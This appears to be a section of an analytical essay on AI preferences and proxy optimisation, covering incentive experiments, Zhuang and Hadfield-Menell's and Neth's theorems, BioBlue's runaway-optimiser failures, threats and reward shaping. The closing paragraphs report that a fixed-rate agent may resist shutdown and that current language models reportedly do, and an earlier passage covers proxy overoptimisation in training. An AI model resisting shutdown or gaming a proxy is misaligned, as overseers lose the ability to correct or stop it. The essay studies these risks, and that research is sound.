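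Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for the outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in the usual way, over outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In half the prompts the model had ranked that outcome highly, and in the other half it had ranked it low. Panels of three other models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

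Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. The margin of error ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is not distinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference. Models wrote no better even when they could save 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated outcome. There was still no effect when the models could reason before writing the essays.

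The models could have done better work. When the prompt simply urged them to try hard, the judges clearly preferred the result in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The sponsor's promise also affected the models' entries, since those written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against those written for no cause.

This also bears on coherence. Suppose a model really wants 1,000 people to live and could write a better essay without losing anything it cares about. If it writes the ordinary essay anyway, its choice is dominated, unless it doesn't want the outcome it picked when asked or doesn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman favour the first explanation and conclude that coherent answers are not evidence of goals that motivate a model. Their results fit the second explanation almost as well. A model may have learned to avoid helping harmful causes even in obvious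 fiction, which would explain why only the harmful promises had an effect.

The evidence is also mixed on whether other behaviour follows the measured preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but that results for task performance were mixed or null. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

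In all of these studies, the models answered hypothetical questions or worked for hypothetical rewards. A more direct test would give a model a budget and several goods that it can use on a task, let it accept or decline a long series of offers, and then compare what it has left with what it would have had if it had declined them all. The researcher wouldn't need to choose a zero point or fit a curve, and "decline" would be a real answer. The researcher would vary the order and setting of the offers without averaging the results, and a model that traded in a cycle would end up with fewer goods. The goods would have to matter to the task, because otherwise a loss might only show that the model likes to trade.

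## What strong optimisation does to an agent with fixed trade-off rates

Suppose an agent passes every test so far. Its trade-off rates contain no cycles and don't depend on what it already has or how an offer is worded, so nobody can money-pump it. People still complain that such agents are *exploitable*, meaning that others can use their rates to leave them with less by their own values. They also complain that such agents are *brittle*, meaning that a small error in their weights, or in the list of things they value, can lead to outcomes their designers would reject. A brittle agent can go wrong without an opponent, and it may be entirely satisfied with the result.

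### Corner outcomes

Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource to divide between two values, and each unit buys one unit of either. Its utility function is a + 1.01b. A unit spent on b always adds slightly more utility than a unit spent on a, so the agent spends all 100 on b. This is a *corner outcome*, in which everything goes to one value. If the weight on b were 0.99 instead, the agent would spend everything on a, so a change of about 2% in one weight moves all 100 units.

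An agent with the utility function ln a + 1.01 ln b instead splits its budget almost evenly. The marginal utility of spending is 1/a on the first value and 1.01/b on the second. The best split makes these equal, so the agent spends 49.75 on a and 50.25 on b. Changing the second weight to 0.99 swaps the two amounts, so only half a unit moves.

Suppose the designers actually value √a + √b. An even split gives the highest possible score, 14.14, and the logarithmic agent's split scores the same to two decimal places. The corner outcome scores 10, which is 29% lower. The agent with constant weights doesn't count this as a loss, because it scores the corner at 101 and the even split at 100.5.

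The damage depends on how many units the agent can shift. If it starts from an even split and can shift only 10, it ends with 40 and 60, which scores 14.07. If it can shift 30, it ends with 20 and 80, which scores 13.42. Taking the last unit from a lowers the designers' score by 0.95, more than taking the first 30 together. So a weak agent with slightly wrong weights can seem safe, and its designers may learn nothing from it about what a stronger one would do.

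Constant weights lead an agent to put everything into one value only if the world also lets it trade the values at a constant rate. Suppose the agent can reach any amounts with a² + b² ≤ 10,000, so that each further unit of one value requires giving up more of the other than the last did. With weights of 1 and 1.01, it then chooses about 70.4 of a and 71.1 of b, and small errors in the weights change the choice only slightly. But a buyer who is too small to affect prices does face a constant rate, and so does an AI system that spends money on her behalf.

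### What a weighted sum cannot choose

An agent with constant weights can never choose some options, whatever the weights are. Suppose it must choose between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), where each pair gives the amounts of two values. With weights w and v, the balanced option scores 0.4w + 0.4v, which is at most 0.8 times the larger weight. One of the other options scores the larger weight itself, so the agent never picks the balanced one. An agent that adds the square roots of the two amounts gives the balanced option 2√0.4, or about 1.26, and each of the others 1, so it picks the balanced one. Mild diminishing returns aren't enough. If the agent raises each amount to the power 0.9 before adding, the balanced option scores only 0.88, while the others still score 1.

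If only averages or totals matter, mixing the two extremes is better than choosing the balanced option. A coin toss between the extremes gives 0.5 of each value on average, and alternating between them over ten rounds gives totals of 5 and 5, while the balanced option gives 4 and 4. This doesn't help someone who needs food and water today and can't live on an average. Even over ten rounds, an agent with equal constant weights has no reason to alternate, because ten rounds of (1, 0) also add up to 10.

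### Values left out altogether

Designers can also leave a value out, which gives it a weight of zero. Suppose they value √a + √b + √c and start with 33.3 units of each, which scores 17.32. They can't measure c, so they give the agent the utility function ln a + ln b. The agent moves everything out of c and ends with 50, 50 and 0, which scores 14.14 by the designers' values. Diminishing returns in the agent's utility function kept a and b in balance but didn't protect c. If the designers had included c with a weight of a tenth, the agent would have kept 4.8 units of it and scored 15.98.

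Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved the general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for her values that depends on only some of those attributes. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited capacity, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot can take any path through the possible states, as long as it eventually gets the proxy as high as it can. If the proxy rises with every attribute it includes and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor.

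Suppose an omitted attribute is above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The proof requires only that the proxy be an increasing function, so it covers logarithms as well as sums.

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for harm. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every proxy and every level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually takes the human below that level when the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough.

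Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. If it raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. In their simulation, true utility likewise rose, levelled off and fell, and the same happened with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

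More recently, Sven Neth has argued in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that the condition for harm is both too weak and too strong. In his example, the true value is happiness plus beauty (x + y), the proxy is happiness alone (x), and the possible combinations are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither amount is negative. An agent that maximises x ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The condition for harm holds here, but whether the outcome is worse depends on the starting point. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

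The floor on beauty explains the second case. If beauty could fall to −1, the agent would end with a total of 3.29, which is worse than either starting point. If it could fall to −10, the total would be −5.68. The theorem shows what happens when floors are low, but they may not be low in a given case.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a lower limit, and someone with such a function can still lose a great deal to a proxy. Neth therefore proposes *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. *Actual Balance* holds if today's state is (3, 3) but not if it is (2, 2). It assumes less about the true utility function than the earlier condition,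 because it depends only on which states are better than today's.

Maximising the true value in Neth's example gives a total of 6.64, and maximising happiness alone gives 2.40 less. Learning how to measure beauty is therefore worth up to 2.40. Maximising happiness alone also leaves the total 1.75 below a starting point of (3, 3).

These results describe where optimisation ends but, as Neth points out, not how fast it gets there. They also assume that the omitted value competes with the measured ones. An employer who maximises output won't drive her workers' rest to zero if exhausted workers produce less, though she will still allow no more rest than output requires. The proof fails in this case because lowering rest frees no capacity.

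A proxy can fail under strong optimisation even if it usually goes along with the real value. Neth notes that the first theorem requires only that the proxy rise with its own attributes, so it also covers a proxy chosen because it correlates with something else the designers want. His example is an academic department that counts publications. At first more papers mean more good research, but later the staff publish variations of the same paper. He also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that the real reward rose and then fell when they trained AI systems against a simplified model of it.

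None of this makes the agent incoherent. Neth considers the suggestion that an AI system should obey the axioms of decision theory. He replies that such a system would maximise some utility function but could still kill everyone.

### Two objectives over a hundred steps

These theorems are about agents that really maximise something, and language models may not. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested what language models do when their instructions and rewards already favour balance. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations, with ten trials per model, each lasting 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the rules, its current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The researchers reported the reward for each objective separately and never added them up.

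In one simulation, the model divides up to 10 units a step between A and B, whose totals start at 110 and 120. The reward is logarithmic, so each added unit earns less as the total grows, and a penalty rises with the gap between the totals. By these formulas, a model that evens out the totals and then splits its units equally earns about 337 points over 100 steps and incurs almost no penalty. A model that puts everything into A earns about 232 points and incurs more than 24,000 in penalties.

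In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a blog post about the project, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that both models often put everything into one objective anyway. A hint to balance the two objectives improved the results a lot, though some runs still failed after a balanced start.

In another simulation, both models had to keep two levels near their targets while the levels drifted at random. Adding a unit earned 1 point, but being 11 units above a target lost the model 110 points a step. Both models often drove one level far past its target, and one model did so by larger and larger amounts. At other times a model stopped correcting one level, although the two were independent and required no trade-off. With only one level to manage, both models mostly succeeded.

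The third kind of task involved a resource that regrows faster when there is more of it. Under the task's formula, a full stock of 20 can supply 5 units a step forever, but a model that empties it gets only 1 unit a step afterwards. One model let the stock build up and then took too little, and the other took too much, though it never emptied the stock.

These failures usually came after tens of sensible steps, when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was far from full. A short series of choices like those in the previous section would therefore miss them. Averaging across runs would also hide them, because runs go wrong at different steps and a run fixed on A cancels out a run fixed on B. Pihlakas and Kuriakose therefore examined the logs by hand.

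Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the pattern as a drift towards maximising a single objective. But the models were not maximising the points they saw, since the penalties were a hundred times larger than the rewards. A model that copies its own recent answers would produce much the same pattern, because after a few replies of "10, 0" it would keep giving them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose accept that copying might explain even the escalating amounts. A researcher could test this by editing the history to show ten balanced replies and checking whether the model continues them, as it would if it were copying, or abandons them, as it would if it were maximising A.

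Another long test suggests that models can fail without fixating on one goal. In Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench, models run a simulated vending machine business, and every model failed in some runs. The causes included misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders, and the failures were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. If developers add up a model's scores for different qualities with constant weights, the model can do well by concentrating on one. They point to a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic that weights helpfulness and harmlessness this way. This remains a conjecture because their experiments didn't vary the training method. They ran ten trials on each of two small, ageing models, so the results show that this failure happens, but not how common it is in the systems people use now.

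### When someone else knows the rates

Exploitation needs another party. Suppose an agent values a unit of beauty at 5 units of comfort, and a seller can supply one by giving up 2 units of comfort. If the agent gives the seller between 2 and 5 units in return, both are better off, and their combined gain is 3, which economists call the *surplus*. A seller who knows the agent's rate and can make one final offer will ask for 4.99. The agent accepts, because a gain of 0.01 is better than nothing. After a thousand such sales, the agent has gained 10 units and the seller 2,990.

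This isn't a money pump, because the agent would have been 10 units worse off if it had declined every offer, and its preferences contain no cycle.

Giving the agent varying rates doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent with diminishing returns will give at most 19 a for 11 b, a seller who knows its utility function can ask for slightly less than 19 a. A constant rate is only easier to discover, since one accepted offer and one refused offer are enough to bound it.

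Competition helps, because a second seller with the same cost will undercut the first until the price is close to 2. Secrecy also helps, but an AI system may struggle to keep its rates secret, because anyone with access to the same model can make it thousands of hypothetical offers before making a real one. Reusens and colleagues did something similar when they worked out what models would pay for a harbour view.

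The agent could instead adopt a policy of refusing any price above 3.5, the price that gives it half the surplus. A seller who knows this will ask for 3.5, and the agent gains 1.5 instead of 0.01. If a seller doesn't know about the policy and asks for 4.99, the agent refuses and misses a gain of 0.01. The policy leaves the agent better off on average if more than one seller in 150 takes it into account. The agent can lose much more if it is wrong about the seller's cost. If the cost is 4, the seller won't accept 3.5, and both sides miss a trade that would have given each of them half a unit.

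An agent can lose more than the surplus to a threat. Suppose it values its garden at 100 units of comfort, and someone who knows this threatens to destroy the garden unless the agent gives him something it values at 99. If the agent believes him, giving in leaves it 1 unit better off than refusing. If it thinks he is only 30% likely to do it, he can ask for 29. He can also repeat the threat later. A hospital that gives survival absolute priority over comfort is even more vulnerable to threats, since it would give up any amount of comfort to remove the smallest risk of a death.

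Repeated threats more closely resemble a money pump, because they leave the agent with the same garden and less comfort, but they differ in that the agent never preferred this outcome to keeping both and could not refuse without risking the garden. Such threats work on any agent that cares about something another person can damage. Knowing the agent's rates only helps the threatener decide how much to demand.

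A policy of never paying changes what the threatener can expect. If destroying the garden takes him 5 units of effort and he knows that the agent won't pay, he gains nothing by making the threat and loses 5 units if he carries it out. Suppose threateners target agents that pay 50% of the time and agents that refuse 10% of the time, and carry out half of the threats that are refused. An agent that pays then loses 49.5 units on average, and one that refuses loses 5. But if threateners ignore the policy, target both kinds of agent 50% of the time and always carry out refused threats, the agent that refuses loses 50 units on average, slightly more than the 49.5 lost by the agent that pays.

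To follow such a policy, the agent has to tell threats from sales. It can ask what would have happened if the other party had never turned up. It would still have had the garden without the threatener, but it would have had no beauty without the seller. This test is harder to apply when a neighbour offers, for a fee, not to cut down a tree that shades the garden. The offer is a sale if he would have cut the tree down anyway and a threat if he thought of it only to get the fee, and the agent may not be able to find out which.

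Refusing also raises a question about coherence. Once a threat arrives, an agent that refuses to pay chooses the worse of its two remaining options by its own values. A policy of refusing is better than a policy of paying, but Gustafsson's argument about the diner doesn't let an agent stick to a policy for that reason. Anyone who agrees with him must either let the agent pay or give it a further value, such as a dislike of rewarding threats. In practice, an AI system's owner might forbid it to pay.

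### Varying rates and caps

Designers can reduce brittleness by replacing constant weights with varying ones. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) does this for the scores that developers use to train language models. It transforms each score before adding the scores up, with settings for the threshold of a satisfactory score, how heavily to penalise scores below it, and how quickly further gains above it lose value. A model can then no longer make up for a terrible score on one quality with a brilliant score on another.

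Diminishing returns protect the qualities included in the utility function, but they can make the agent give up more under threat. Suppose an agent has 10 a and 90 b, and someone threatens to take 9 of its a. With the utility function a + b, it will give up at most 9 b to prevent this. With ln a + ln b, it will give up as much as 81 b, because having 1 a and 90 b is as bad as having 10 a and 9 b.

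A cap can protect a value that nobody listed. Suppose an agent counts a and b only up to 40 units each, and it starts with 33.3 units each of a, b and the omitted c. It takes the 13.3 units it needs to fill both caps from c. If it then leaves the rest alone, c keeps 20 units. By the designers' measure, the result scores 17.12, compared with 14.14 for logarithms and a best possible score of 17.32. Pihlakas makes a related argument for giving AI systems targets to stay near, as a body does with its temperature, because an agent gains nothing by going past a target.

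The protection depends on setting the caps well. If they are 60 each, the agent fills one, uses the rest on the other, and leaves c with nothing. The protection also depends on the agent stopping when it reaches a cap. An agent that is 99% sure it has reached 40 may use the remaining 20 units to become more certain.

### Uncertainty about the rates

An agent that is unsure which constant weights are right doesn't hedge, because averaging several sets of constant weights gives another set of constant weights. Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends in one of two squares, but doesn't know which. If it can't learn more, its best plan is to go to the likelier square and stay there. The same happens when an agent divides 100 units between a and b. If it thinks there is a 50.5% chance that only b matters and a 49.5% chance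 that only a does, each unit is worth 0.505 on b and 0.495 on a, so it puts all 100 units into b.

Armstrong argues that such behaviour is optimal given what the robot knows. He thinks we fear it because we know something about the rewards that we haven't told the robot. If we told the robot that the value it should pursue has diminishing returns, and it used square roots to represent them, it would split its units 49 to 51.

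An agent can also hedge by judging each plan by its worst possible score. Suppose it isn't sure whether the weights are 1 and 1.01 or 1.01 and 1. An even split scores 100.5 either way, while spending everything on b might score only 100, so it chooses the even split. Neth notes that machine learning researchers use sets of proxies in a similar way, but that a set can still omit something nobody can measure.

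Uncertainty helps more if the agent can ask. If it could find out whether a or b matters before using anything, it would use all 100 units well, whereas guessing uses an average of 50.5 well. It would therefore give up as many as 49.5 units for the answer. This gives it a strong reason to let people correct it, but only while it remains unsure. The right answer must also be among the possibilities it considers, because an agent that is choosing between a and b will never ask about c.

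### Limits on optimisation

Designers can also limit how much the agent changes. In the example with three values, if the logarithmic agent may move only 10 units out of c, the score falls from 17.32 to 17.21, compared with 14.14 under full optimisation. But a limit also blocks improvements. If the world starts at 80, 10 and 10, even an agent with exactly the right values can raise the score only from 15.27 to 16.11 with the same 10-unit limit.

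Developers of language models often use a softer limit, in which training rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for changing how likely it is to give each answer. This can fail if a few very unlikely answers have enormous scoring errors. Suppose one answer in a trillion scores a million points too high. If the model learns to give it once in every thousand replies, its average score rises by 1,000, but relative entropy, the usual measure of change, is only about 0.02. It would be about 28 if the model gave that answer every time.

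Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that can hold every omitted attribute exactly where it is. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. They concede that it is hard to build a robot that leaves alone a long list of things nobody has specified.

Alternatively, the human can keep changing the proxy. This works only if the robot wastes nothing. If it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest course is to switch it off at once. For a robot that wastes nothing, an attribute's *sensitivity* is how much a little more of it adds to true utility, divided by how much capacity that addition uses. On the content website, the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. When the four attributes are at 2, 2, 6 and 6, the proxy should contain revenue and engagement, and raising them helps until all four reach 5. If the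 human always picks the most and least sensitive attributes for the proxy and the robot holds the others fixed, the process leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this assumes away the problem. To find the most sensitive attributes, the human has to measure all of them as well as true utility, and she used a proxy because she couldn't. He prefers a rougher method, which is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and try to build a better one. That requires people to notice when things are getting worse, but the harm may come late or have another cause.

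It also requires the system to let people switch it off. An agent with fixed rates that expects to get more of what it values by continuing to run has a reason to resist, and its coherence doesn't weaken that reason. Neth says there is some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting AI systems to accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.
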